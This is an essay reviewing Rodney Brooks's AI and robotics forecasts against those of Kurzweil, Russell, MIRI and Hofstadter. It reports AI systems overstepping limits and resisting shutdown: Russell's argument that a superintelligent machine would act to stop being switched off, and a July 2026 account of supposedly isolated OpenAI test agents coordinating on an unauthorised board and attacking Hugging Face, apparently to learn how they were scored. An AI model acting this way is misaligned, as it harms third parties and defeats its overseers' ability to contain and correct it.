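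The writer Martin Ford interviewed 23 AI researchers and entrepreneurs for *Architects of Intelligence* (Ford 2018) and asked each for the year by which human-level AI would have a 50 percent chance of existing. Five declined to guess, and the other 18 guesses averaged 2099. Most wanted to stay anonymous, but Kurzweil and Brooks let Ford print their names. Kurzweil's guess, 2029, was the earliest, and Brooks's, 2200, was the latest. Brooks was not alone in expecting a long wait, since seven of the 18 guesses were 2118 or later. Without his guess, the average would still be 2093.

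| Year | What Brooks was predicting | His forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Truly artificial intelligence | Not before 2030; ten years or a hundred for the abilities it needs |
| 2014 | AI with the intentions of a lizard | Within 30 years, with spectacular luck |
| 2014 | Malevolent AI | Not in the next few hundred years |
| 2017 | A machine like a dog | Maybe 50 to 100 years |
| 2017 | A machine like a person | Well over 100 years |
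| 2018 | Human-level AI, with even odds | 2200 |

In 2017, Brooks's earliest date for a humanlike machine was later than the latest date he had given in 2008. Part of the difference is that he had added consciousness to the criteria, which nobody knows how to measure. But Ford did not ask about consciousness, and Brooks still said 2200. He had moved his forecast later during years when, as he acknowledged, deep learning was improving much faster than AI researchers had expected.

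Brooks's forecasts aren't entirely consistent either. Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018) reports that he called Kurzweil's 2029 date "nonsense" and said machines would only be as smart as a mouse by then. Mouse-level machines in eleven years is a much more optimistic forecast than lizard-level machines in thirty, unless he meant the mouse as an upper limit.

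Larger surveys have produced earlier dates. According to AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, the year with even odds was 2060 in a 2022 survey and 2047 in a much larger one in 2023. These surveys had different respondents and somewhat different questions, so they can't show that Brooks was wrong, but his date looks more unusual beside them than beside Ford's.

### Whether a distant date is a reason to relax

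Brooks's 2014 post relied on a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. They found no difference between the predictions of experts and those of other people, and a strong tendency to predict that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away. Brooks concluded that nobody knows when it will arrive, and he told everybody to relax.

Sotala objected that these two statements don't go together. If nobody knows, he wrote, human-level AI might come soon or a long time from now, and we shouldn't be too confident in either direction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had published the study, developed the point in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015). It argued that somebody in 1850 could reasonably have doubted that heavier-than-air flying machines would be built within sixty years, but had no basis for saying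 they were centuries away. MIRI also pointed out that Bostrom was less confident than the surveyed experts that human-level AI would come early. He argued for starting safety work right away because of how long it might take. If human-level AI were 200 years away and a safe version 250 years away, the long wait would not be much comfort.

Even Brooks's own date leaves some room for worry. He gave 2200 as the point of even odds, 182 years after Ford's interviews. If the chance of success were the same every year, the probability that human-level AI has arrived after *t* years would be

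1 − 2^(−t/182)

which is about 11 percent after 30 years and 17 percent after 50. Brooks would probably reject the assumption. He told Ford that biological systems rely on hundreds of algorithms and that we would need hundreds more before making that sort of progress, so he would put the chance in the early decades close to zero. But he also said that nobody can predict when those algorithms will turn up, and that makes it hard to rule out their turning up soon.

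Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, used nuclear energy as a counterexample. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "the merest moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In a passage that a commenter copied onto the forum LessWrong, Russell concluded that the gap between "impossible" and possible may sometimes be hours rather than the centuries Brooks suggested. This is one case, chosen because it came out that way, and many of the 95 predictions came from people who expected a breakthrough and didn't get one. But it does show that when an expert can't see how to do something, that is poor evidence that it will take a long time.

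Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), added that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. The comparison supports starting early, but asteroid engineers would know what they were trying to deflect. Someone who agrees with Brooks can say that safety work on a machine nobody knows how to design may address the wrong machine. That is a stronger reason to choose the early work carefully than to do none.

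### Seven errors

Brooks (2017) made his fullest case in a blog essay, *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, which MIT Technology Review also published under a slightly different title. He attacked forecasts about human-level AI, the singularity, machines with the wrong values, and evil machines that set out to destroy us. He still thought human-level AI was possible in principle, and wrote that he would never have started working on AI otherwise.

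The futurist Roy Amara said that we tend to overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Brooks's example is GPS. The US military began launching the satellites in 1978 to help it place bombs accurately, nearly cancelled the programme several times, and did not generally accept that it was useful until the early 2000s. Now GPS helps keep the electrical grid running and helps farmers decide which seeds to plant where. Brooks thought that people had overestimated AI in the 1960s and the 1980s and were doing so again, but were probably underestimating its long-term effects. A reader commented that a slow start followed by a surprise is what exponential growth looks like, so the GPS story gives some support to the forecasters Brooks was criticising.

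**Imagining magic.** Brooks imagines showing an iPhone to Isaac Newton. After seeing it play films and display his own *Principia*, Newton cannot guess what else it might do. He could as easily believe that it turns lead into gold as that it needs recharging. Brooks complained that people defended their fears of AI in the same way, by telling him that he did not understand how powerful it would be. He was right that nobody can refute that claim. But a limit on machine intelligence is reassuring only if it is near our own level. And if the properties of such a machine are "completely unknown", as he wrote, we don't know that it would be safe either.

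Brooks distinguishes *performance*, success at one task, from *competence*, the wider ability we infer from it. When a person tells us that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we assume that they also know roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether people can eat one. This inference is usually right for people, but it was wrong for the image-labelling programs of 2017, which could produce the caption without understanding what a person was.

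He had worked out the distinction earlier, in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015). A chess program on a laptop outplays any human, but it can't explain why a type of move is good and doesn't know it is playing a game. A program that correctly labelled a picture of a baby with a stuffed toy might give the same label to a collage of baby parts, because it couldn't check where the eyes should be in relation to the feet.

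In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence*, a series of four blog essays from 2018, Brooks proposed two jobs as tests of a machine's competence, in place of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. The jobs were looking after an elderly person at home and planning the logistics of complex services. Either one would reveal whether a machine had only learned a demonstration.

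Current AI models can caption the Frisbee photograph and answer Brooks's questions about it. In 2017 he also wrote that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. Large language models now routinely explain and write code of that length. He was still right to warn against inferring a general ability from one success, but the warning applies less as machines succeed at more of the related tasks.

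The distinction also matters less for assessing danger than for forecasting. MIRI asked readers to imagine being trapped on a giant chessboard with Deep Blue moving the pieces. They would care how well it played, but not whether it knew it was playing chess.

Brooks borrowed the term "suitcase words" from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, for words with many meanings, such as "learn". Learning to use chopsticks is very different from learning a tune, and machine learning in 2017 was different from both, because engineers had to prepare the data and build a custom structure for each new problem. When people hear that a machine has "learned" something, they imagine it learning as a person does. Brooks listed more than twenty verbs that researchers had used in this way, including "hallucinate", "imagine" and "understand".

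**Exponentials.** The iPod figures from his 2007 keynote return here as a warning. Brooks recalled showing them to sponsors when he ran CSAIL, and now he extended the same curve to 2017:

| | Forecast for 2017 | Actual in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in storage since 2007 | 1,024 times | 0.8 times |
| Largest iPod | about 160,000 GB | 128 GB |

The forecast was more than 1,200 times too high. Even the best iPhone, which cost more than $400, had only 256 GB. Brooks argued that customers stopped asking for more because 160 GB was enough for any reasonable person's music. He wrote that an apparent exponential can also fail because it reaches a physical limit, as he thought Moore's law was doing, or because it was never an exponential at all. He put AI in the last group. Deep learning had taken thirty years to work and nobody had seen it coming, so he called it an isolated event, and nobody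 can predict from one such event when the next will come.

The iPod example shows the danger of fitting a curve to five points, but Kurzweil relies on a different trend, the amount of computing a dollar buys, which by his count kept growing while the iPod stalled. Brooks's main objection is to the claim that cheaper computing leads to better AI. That objection has weakened somewhat, because much of the progress since 2017 has come from training bigger networks on more data with more computing power.

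**Hollywood scenarios.** Brooks had warned in 2007 against imagining advanced AI in an otherwise unchanged world, and here he took his examples from films. In *Blade Runner*, the detective uses a pay phone to call a robot almost indistinguishable from a human. Brooks thought many AI pessimists made the same mistake by imagining a superintelligence in the world of 2017. He concluded that we would have plenty of experience with less advanced machines first, and this became his main answer to AI doom.

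**Speed of deployment.** Software companies can release a new version every hour because it costs them almost nothing, but hardware stays in use for decades. The US Air Force was still flying B-52s built in the early 1960s, and new factories ran on controllers that imitate the electrical relays of 1968. On the day he was writing, Brooks found Tesla advertising for technicians to maintain such controllers. The progress of self-driving cars had encouraged him in 2007, but he now thought that real deployment might come between 2027 and 2047, four to six decades after a van drove itself 20 kilometres along a German motorway in 1987.

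This is the best supported of the seven errors and a strong objection to forecasts that robots will take half of all jobs in ten or twenty years. It is a weaker objection to fears about AI itself, because a dangerous program could do much of its harm without new hardware, through people and through computers that already run new software every hour.

### Kurzweil's death and Bostrom's qualms

Brooks mixes these arguments with a lot of teasing. In 2017 he told IEEE Spectrum that human-level machines would not come in Kurzweil's lifetime, and that Kurzweil, despite his fervent wishes, would die within a few decades. He added that within twenty years robots would help ageing baby boomers at home, including Kurzweil, "who will still not be immortal". A year later he told Ford: "Whenever I see Kurzweil I remind him that he is going to die." Ford said this was mean. Brooks replied that he himself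 was going to die too, but that Kurzweil didn't like having it pointed out because he was "one of these techno-religion people".

Besides its jokes, the essay makes an argument about mind uploading. Biologists had known for about thirty years how the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* connect, and hundreds of people had studied them. Yet OpenWorm, a project to simulate the worm from the bottom up, was by its own account not yet halfway there. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons. Brooks therefore advised anyone hoping to survive as a brain simulation to put off dying for another couple of centuries.

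The rest of Brooks's case is ridicule. Kurzweil's dates should be judged on the evidence he gives for them, even though he may well want to live forever and that may bias him towards early dates. Brooks's comparison with religion, which goes back to his 2002 book, doesn't address that evidence either. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier took the comparison further in *The Myth Of AI* (2014), arguing that a religious story about AI does practical harm, for example by hiding the millions of human translators whose work automatic translation depends on.

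Kurzweil told IEEE Spectrum that the best way to keep AI safe is "to essentially merge with it". Brooks had offered nearly the same reassurance in the magazine nine years earlier.

Brooks said he had no qualms about machines with human-level intelligence. He said the world would change so much in 100 years that nobody could imagine it, and that "Qualming in the face of zero facts or understanding is a fun parlor game" but not generally useful, adding that this included Bostrom. His argument only works if human-level AI is more than a century away. On the same page, Bostrom said a few decades was credible, with great uncertainty in both directions. He also had a specific worry, that engineers might not know how to keep a system behaving as intended as it became more intelligent. Later that year, Brooks admitted that he had been "a little snarky".

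### Paperclips and horses

Brooks gave more attention to the fear that a machine might pursue the wrong goal. Bostrom and others illustrate it with a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns everything it can reach into them. Brooks answered that no such program could exist, because a machine clever enough to subvert human society would also be clever enough to understand the trouble it was causing.

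Russell quoted this argument in 2019 and replied that understanding a problem is different from caring about it. He had described the underlying mechanism in an earlier reply to Brooks and others, which MIRI reproduced. If a machine's objective depends on only some of the variables it controls, it will often push the others to extreme values, including ones that matter to us.

For example, a program has 100 tonnes of steel to divide between paperclips and tractors, and its score is the number of paperclips. It puts all the steel into paperclips. Telling it how many farmers will go hungry does not change its answer unless its score includes hungry farmers or it predicts that the farmers will come and stop it.

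Brooks would have to reply that a really intelligent machine would not have such a crude goal. That may be true of the machines people eventually build, but intelligence alone doesn't guarantee it. As evidence of a general problem, Russell said that social media algorithms designed to get more clicks had learned to manipulate what people want.

MIRI also rejected the idea in Brooks's 2014 post that a dangerous machine must be malevolent. In 2012, faulty trading software that had no ill will lost Knight Capital $440 million in forty-five minutes. The losses stopped within the hour, which makes the example less frightening. MIRI and Brooks disagree about whether people could still step in if the program were much better at planning than they are.

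Some researchers hoped to prove mathematically that an AI shares our goals. Brooks called this a vain hope, because large teams working for years can't prove that a 1,000-line program is safe from hackers. He added that people have lived with horses, which are stronger than us and have desires of their own, for thousands of years without "a single theorem about horses". He may well be right about proofs, but if we can't prove that a machine is safe, we have more reason to worry about it. Horses are also less intelligent than we are, so our position would be closer to that of Russell's example, the chimpanzee, which survives because we allow it.

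### Less dangerous machines first

Brooks's best argument against AI doom is that people would correct their robots as they went along, which he had already told Salon in 2002. In 2017 he wrote that arrogant and unpleasant machines would come first, then annoying ones, then "really grumpy" ones, then machines somewhat less intelligent and belligerent than an evil superintelligence. People would change both the machines and the world in the meantime. He allowed that there could be difficulties but said they would not be as sudden as many people think. In the abstract of his 2018 *Strachey Lecture* at Oxford, he wrote that the mundane would have the big consequences.

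Engineers do make most technology safer this way, but the argument depends on three conditions. The early machines must fail in the same way as the later ones, or we learn nothing about the later ones by correcting them. People must have enough time between generations, and Bostrom thought they would have very little, because he expected an intelligence explosion soon after the first human-level machine. And the people who can fix a problem must have a reason to.

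Brooks's own example of a machine with badly chosen goals is the advertising software that shows you airline tickets just after you have bought one. Everybody notices this, but it is a small nuisance to travellers, and they don't run the software. Russell made a more serious version of the point against the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had argued that the culture of safety in advanced societies would deal with AI's risks. He answered that the same culture had produced Chernobyl, Fukushima and global warming, and that a working culture of safety consists of people pointing out what could go wrong.

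Machines that can plan pose a further difficulty. An annoying machine that doesn't know we might switch it off will go on being annoying until we do. Russell argued that a superintelligent machine would already have thought of the switch and taken steps to prevent its use, because it can't achieve its objective if it is off. Correction could then work well for a long time and stop working just when it was most needed.

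A reader of the 2017 essay compared Brooks's reasoning to complacency about climate change and warned that politicians like to hear that little will change. Brooks answered that there was data for global warming but "no evidence at all" that superintelligent machines were possible. His reply goes further than the essay, which accepted that human-level AI was possible in principle, and nobody has shown that machines must stop at that level.

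In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, published in IEEE Spectrum in 2021, Brooks observed that nearly every successful use of AI either keeps a person somewhere in the loop or takes place where mistakes do little harm. For example, a Roomba that misses a patch of floor leaves some dust behind. Gradual correction works under these conditions because somebody sees each mistake and can tolerate it. But Brooks was describing what companies had already done, and a company has a reason to take the person out of the loop if that saves money.

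## Brooks's dated predictions and how they have fared, 2018–2026

On 1 January 2018, a few months after his essay on the seven errors, Brooks published *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks 2018). It listed what he expected in self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human space travel, and gave a year for nearly all of it. He wrote that pundits, himself included, took no responsibility for being wrong, and he promised to review the list every 1 January until 2050, when he will have just turned 95.

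### How the system works

Brooks uses three labels:

- NET ("no earlier than") 2030 means that the thing will not happen before 2030.
- BY 2030 means that it will have happened by 2030.
- NIML ("not in my lifetime") means that it will not happen before 1 January 2050.

An entry with both a NET ("no earlier than") and a BY date gives a window. When a date arrives, Brooks colours it to show whether the prediction was accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. He leaves the original wording unchanged and adds comments beside it.

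Brooks chose the dates by asking how much of a technology already existed. If nobody had shown it working even in a laboratory, he assumed it was a very long way off, and a prototype shortened the wait only a little. If people already used versions of it widely and it needed only gradual improvement, he thought it might come fairly soon. He considered electric cars easy because manufacturers had a century of experience with brakes, wheels and windscreen wipers. He considered the hyperloop, a scheme to send passengers through a tube at hundreds of miles an hour, hard because engineers would have to invent almost every part of it.

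Brooks's method proved too optimistic when he tested it on a case whose outcome he knew, although readers thought his forecasts gloomy. Engineers had defined IPv6, a new addressing system for the internet, by 1996 because the old one was running out of addresses. There were no technical obstacles, so his method would have predicted universal use by about 2010. At the end of 2017, IPv6 carried between 2 and 20 percent of traffic, depending on the category.

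The method works best for things that engineers can describe in advance. Human-level AI is not one of them, and Brooks guessed at the field's progress. He wrote that the field was less than 1 percent of the way to human-level intelligence and physical ability, then admitted that he had made the figure up and apologised in case it was ten times too high.

### The AI and robotics predictions

The list has 14 entries on AI and robotics. By July 2026 Brooks had scored every date before 2030.

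| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's score or comment |
|---|---|---|
| Academics grumble about the limits of deep learning | BY 2017 | "Already happening" in 2018 |
| The technical press reports those limits | BY 2018 | Scored |
| The popular press runs stories that the era of deep learning is over | BY 2020 | Scored |
| Investors want more than "X + Deep Learning" | NET 2021 | Scored; he called the entry a little cynical |
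| Press and researchers move beyond the Turing test | NET 2022 | Has happened |
| A generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Happened in 2023 |
| A conversational agent with long-term context that does not fall into obvious patterns | Lab NET 2023, deployed 2025 | Too optimistic |
| A robot that delivers a package from a vehicle to inside the front door | Lab NET 2025, deployed NET 2028 | Called right early; no plausible demonstration |
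| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Lab NET 2026, expensive product NET 2030, affordable NET 2035 | No lab demonstration; later dates open |
| A robot that helps old people with several physical tasks | NET 2028 | Called right early; "much, much further away" |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Open; progress "very slow" |
| An AI system with an ongoing existence, at the level of a mouse | NET 2030 | Open |
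| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | NET 2048 | Open |
| A robot with any real idea of its own existence, or of people as a six-year-old understands them | NIML | Open |

The mouse entry shows that Brooks meant an upper limit when he told Axios later that year that machines would only be as smart as a mouse by 2029. The dog entry is a little harder to reconcile with his earlier estimate. In 2017 he had expected to wait 50 to 100 years for a machine as intelligent and conscious as a dog, and 2048 is only thirty years from 2018. But 2048 is the earliest possible date, and the robot only has to *seem* like a dog. One reader, noting that word, suggested that developers could take short cuts and that people might have a pet-like experience with a robot within five years. The entry does not specify who must be convinced or for how long, so in 2048 people could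 disagree about whether it has been met.

Brooks predicted that understanding people would take AI the longest. In 2008 he thought the abilities needed for human-level AI, including an eight-year-old's social understanding, might take ten years or a hundred. In 2018 he predicted that no machine would have even a six-year-old's understanding of people before 2050.

### The January 2026 scorecard

In his eighth review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that his predictions had held up pretty well but had been a little too optimistic overall.

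Brooks says he nearly made a mistaken prediction about Bitcoin, which had reached $14,377 the day before he published the 2018 list. He thought the price was pure speculation and almost gave a date for its fall to $200, but left it out because he knew nothing about pricing cryptocurrency. He singled out SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket as a surprise. It had launched 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times by January 2026. Brooks calculates that launches of this complicated piece of hardware grew 38 percent a year for eight years, which is the kind of sustained exponential growth he usually tells people not to expect.

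Brooks answers "No and yes" when the question is whether he saw large language models coming. He had predicted that AI's next big thing would arrive between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody had already published papers about it. ChatGPT became a sensation in 2023, and it relies on the transformer, a network design that Google researchers had described in the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) counted the prediction as a success. In a passage reproduced by the blog New Savanna (2024), Brooks explained that new things in AI always happen that way, and that he had found what they had in common. By 2026 he was calling the date lucky.

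Brooks did not know what the next big thing would be. In January 2023, with ChatGPT already out, he guessed it would be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. He also wrote then that the new models would neither save nor destroy mankind, and that those who expected either outcome should calm down. Hofstadter said publicly the same year that he was terrified.

Brooks was surprised by how well the models worked. In his seventh review, Brooks (2025) wrote that they had "miraculously" inferred some kind of representation partly independent of any one human language, since they could translate between languages. He chose the word because nobody really understood why the models could do what they did.

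Brooks was running out of dates to score, so he added five predictions for the decade to 1 January 2036. He first posted them on social media in March 2025, and then on his blog, where Brooks (2025), in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, noted that they imply nothing about later years:

1. The quantum computers that succeed will imitate particular physical systems directly, mainly for work on materials and physics, rather than run general calculations.
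2. In the United States, Google's Waymo and Amazon's Zoox will determine whether self-driving cars succeed. The key measure will be how often people have to intervene.
3. Robot hands in real use will still be "pathetic" beside human hands after 2036. Walking humanoid robots will be unsafe near people unless someone invents new mechanisms.
4. Researchers will try artificial neurons that go well beyond the 1960 design, but there will be no clear winner by 2036.
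5. Language models that can explain which data led to which outputs will be the key to useful products. Companies will compete over mechanisms for keeping models boxed in.

The fourth needs some explanation. Each unit in today's networks multiplies its inputs *x* by learned weights *w*, adds an adjustable threshold *a*, and passes the sum through a squashing function *f*:

output = *f*(*a* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ)

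Bernard Widrow drew essentially this unit in a 1960 report, and neuroscientists have learned much about real neurons since. Brooks expects high costs to drive the search for something better. Training a large model costs billions of dollars, and its hundreds of billions of weights fill more than a terabyte of expensive memory, too much for a phone or a cheap robot.

Two of the five predictions would be hard to prove wrong. Brooks adds that robot hands may improve markedly in ten years and still be pathetic, but he gives no measurement that would settle whether they are. The fifth prediction is mostly a judgment about what will turn out to be important. The second prediction is much stricter, because it would be wrong if Tesla or a newcomer built the leading service.

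### Which predictions could fail

Only five of the 14 AI and robotics entries have a BY date, and three of those are about what academics and journalists would say. Such a prediction can come true even if what they say is wrong. For example, anyone who wrote in 2020 that the era of deep learning was over was badly wrong, since language models are built with deep learning.

That also complicates his successful prediction of a next big thing "beyond deep learning". Brooks describes language models as the same kind of network with many more layers. When he published the list, a reader he addressed as Yann objected that the general idea of deep learning was not going away. Brooks replied that he meant the hype would move to a new poster child. On that reading he was right that attention would shift, but the new systems came from more of the technology he expected people to tire of.

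The conversational agent is the only entry in which Brooks predicted a particular ability by a year that has now passed. He marked the prediction as a failure. He accepted that ChatGPT did not fall into repetitive patterns, but its only updatable memory was the text of the current conversation, and he thought an agent needed something like episodic memory. He may have judged the prediction too harshly, because some chatbots now keep notes from earlier conversations.

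A NET date can also fail if the thing arrives early. Brooks (2020) recorded that, a year earlier, he had marked one of his dates as too pessimistic. His dates were bold when he chose them. He keeps a list of twenty predictions about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017, and he says in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (Brooks, 2023) that they were part of his reason for making his own. His predictions have fared far better than theirs. Eighteen of the twenty had fallen due by the end of 2025, and none of those had come true, even late.

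But a NET ("no earlier than") date can't be proved wrong for being too early. A robot that helps old people out of bed would satisfy "no earlier than 2028" whether it arrived in 2028 or 2128. This became obvious in July 2026, when Brooks (2026) retired the long tables in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He scored seven more dates ahead of time, which left 19 open, five of them "not in my lifetime". Six of the seven were NET dates that he got right because the events had not happened. The seventh was a BY date, for space tourists to be making short flights more than once a week by 2026, and he conceded that he had been too optimistic.

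Brooks calls his dates for people on Mars, 2032 and 2036, wildly optimistic, but expects to mark them "not wrong" because he wrote NET ("no earlier than"). Yet he says his dates for home robots are "in real danger" because nobody has demonstrated one, although only a robot that arrived early could prove a NET date wrong. He seems to treat the dates as estimates when he criticises himself and as lower limits when he keeps score. If they are estimates, he has repeatedly been too optimistic about robots, which is good evidence for his view that robots are hard, but not for his skill at predicting when they will arrive.

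Brooks's most disputed score concerns taxis. In 2018 he predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. He acknowledged that by January 2025 Waymo was running something that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco. Instead of marking himself wrong, he introduced a new category, "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have happened but are not what companies had promised, and pointed out that Waymo's cars call for human help.

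In *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), a forum discussion of that review, one commenter said Brooks's standard was so broad and ambiguous that probably nothing Waymo did would meet it. Brooks had reported that people sent the cars instructions every mile or two, but the commenter had heard it was every hundred miles or more. Another commenter thought a credible forecaster should use an independent prediction site.

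Brooks counts the helpers because a taxi that needs paid staff loses part of the saving from having no driver. On 20 December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from staff. Waymo said that the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests piled up faster than staff could answer them, and stationary cars blocked intersections.

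Even so, he has not applied his standard consistently. In July 2026 he announced that he would now accept services with remote helpers for the entry on driverless taxis in 50 large cities before 2028. The change did not affect that score, because Waymo had service in five cities in 2025, hoped for ten in 2026 and would then have to expand fivefold in a single year. If he accepted remote helpers for the 2032 entry as well, his only remaining defence would be that Waymo's cars often choose their own place to stop. Passengers in San Francisco have been riding without a driver for years, and most people would call the 2032 entry a miss, or at least a partial one.

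### Cars, humanoid robots and intelligence

Brooks has been right about humanoid robots so far, and he has long experience with them. His group at MIT began building them in 1992, and his company Rethink Robotics put thousands of robots with human-like upper bodies into factories. In the January 2026 review he observed that companies operate their humanoids remotely in all in-person demonstrations of handling objects, that the batteries last minutes rather than hours, and that a robot that falls over needs a person to pick it up. One chief executive had promised humanoids in 10 percent of American homes by 2030. Brooks's present company, Robust.AI, sells wheeled robots for warehouses, so he is not neutral. But the Wall Street Journal had just reported that several heads of humanoid companies, who stood to gain from optimism, were also calling the field overhyped.

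His explanation relies on a distinction he has made since 1991 between a *situated* robot, which responds to the here and now rather than to an abstract description of the world, and an *embodied* one, whose body takes part in the world and feels the immediate effect of its own actions. A robot face that talks and responds to a person's expression is situated but barely embodied, because it never pushes against anything. A robot cart that steers round people and yields when somebody grabs it is both. Brooks thinks that companies training humanoids on video are trying to remove the body from the problem, along with its forces and inertia, and that this won't work for hands. Removing the body does work for suction grippers, which have improved a great deal. The cup bends to fit the package and the vacuum holds it, so the robot mostly has to choose where to place the cup.

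He also has a rule about reliability. It takes at least ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration for a robot to work 99.9 percent of the time, and ten more years for each further nine. He thinks real work needs between four and six nines:

| Success rate | Years after a laboratory demonstration |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 10 |
| 99.99% | 20 |
| 99.999% | 30 |
| 99.9999% | 40 |

The ten-year steps are a rule of thumb, but they show why Brooks's record on robots does not carry over to machine intelligence in general. A robot lifting an old woman out of the bath has to succeed every time, whereas a program that writes code can test each attempt and hand over one that passes. Somebody could therefore accept everything he says about robot hands and self-driving taxis and still expect machines to reason at a human level within a few years, without matching human physical skills.

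### Language models in 2026

Brooks argues that a language model produces something that sounds like an answer rather than an actual answer. It has learned which word is likely to come next, not facts about the world, so it mixes truth with invention. He saw this when he was adapting an old compiler to Apple's new chips. ChatGPT gave him detailed instructions with plausible names for the library functions he needed, but those functions did not exist. In January 2025 he wrote that the models were essentially looking up the question in their weights and merging answers that people had already written. He doubted that making them bigger would help much more, and he said that AI was not about to replace scientists or end coding as a job.

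The claim about looking things up is hardest to defend in mathematics, because nobody can look up the proof of an unsolved problem. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to The Next Web, OpenAI cautioned that the others could contain errors. If even a modest share of the new results hold up, "merging" must include much of what people normally call reasoning.

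Yet Brooks was right about what makes such models useful. In January 2026 he wrote that boxing them in helps and that more training does not necessarily do so. Lean boxes them in well, since it rejects a false proof however plausible it sounds. Compilers and tests do a similar job for code, and Brooks praised the new coding assistants for real progress in what he called a "high impact, but narrow use field".

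"Narrow" now seems a strange word for AI's role in coding. Anthropic (2026) reports in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026. This is a company's figure about its own product, and it measures the quantity of code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads. Brooks would expect that gap, because writing a program is only the first step towards getting people to use it.

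His fifth prediction, that the real contest would be over boxing models in, looked much better after July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack. METR's main explanation was that they were trying to find out how the test scored them.

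This is awkward for Brooks's 2014 claim that malevolent AI was centuries away, partly because it would need better hands or tools than ours. As far as anyone can tell, the agents were not malevolent, but they did harm without bodies. They were arguably situated by his 1991 definition, since they acted on live computer systems and responded to the results. His prediction that people would correct their unpleasant machines one at a time fared better. OpenAI moved to contain the agents when it traced the attack to them, but by its account it did so on 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

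Brooks's latest post, *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), appeared less than three weeks after the attack and separates four speeds that he thinks people confuse. A research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and neural networks took about sixty to get from the artificial neuron of 1960 to today's language models. Hype takes months, and AI agents appear in the post only as an example of it. In mid-2025 no bus in San Francisco had advertised them, and a year later nearly every AI advertisement on a bus did. Large-scale use takes twenty years or more even for software, as it did for the operating system Linux and its ancestor Unix, and a technology needs over fifty years of wide use to reshape the world's economy.

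A reader asked whether these cycles were getting shorter, especially with generative AI. Brooks replied that the reader was making the "this time is different" mistake, wanted to be among the chosen, and was wrong. The question deserved a better answer. Hardly anyone denies that factories and hospitals change slowly, but the intelligence explosion concerns the first of the four speeds, how quickly researchers turn ideas into working systems. Brooks's sixty-year record covers what human researchers achieved on their own, so it can't show how long the next idea will take if machines do much of the work.

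## Douglas Hofstadter as a worried sceptic, 1979–2008

Hofstadter published a list of predictions about AI almost forty years before Brooks did. Near the end of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he asks himself ten questions about the future of the field and answers each with a "speculation", without giving dates. In several answers he describes the qualities a program would need before it could do something people do, so anybody could refute one by writing a program that did it without those qualities. Somebody did this in chess, but the result in music was less clear and upset him much more.

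### The speculations of 1979

Hofstadter never doubted that a machine could think. He saw the philosophers John Searle and Hubert Dreyfus, whom Brooks also argued with, as his opponents. He thought they had failed to understand that a brain is matter that obeys physical laws. In theory a computer can simulate it, down to the neurons and the chemicals that pass between them.

He also thought the simulation would need to reproduce what he calls a "strange loop". A brain builds a picture of its surroundings because the picture helps it survive. The brain is part of those surroundings, so the picture has to include the brain itself. Hofstadter thinks that what each of us means by "I" is nothing more than such a loop. It exists many levels above the neurons, and no single neuron has a concept of chess or of itself, much as no ant has a plan for the colony. A machine could have the same loop in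 a different material, but its makers would have to get all those levels right. The mathematician Jack Schwartz estimated that such a machine was a hundred Nobel Prizes' worth of discoveries away.

One of the ten questions was whether there would be chess programs that could beat anyone. Hofstadter answered no. He expected that any program able to do so would have general intelligence and be as moody as a person, and that it might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

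Hofstadter got this view partly from his friend Eliot Hearst, a chess champion and psychology professor who had written about how experts choose their moves. Strong players recognise a position as a familiar kind that calls for a familiar kind of strategy. The programs of the time instead tried out enormous numbers of moves. Hearst concluded that no program would match the best players without a general ability to recognise patterns and grasp abstract concepts.

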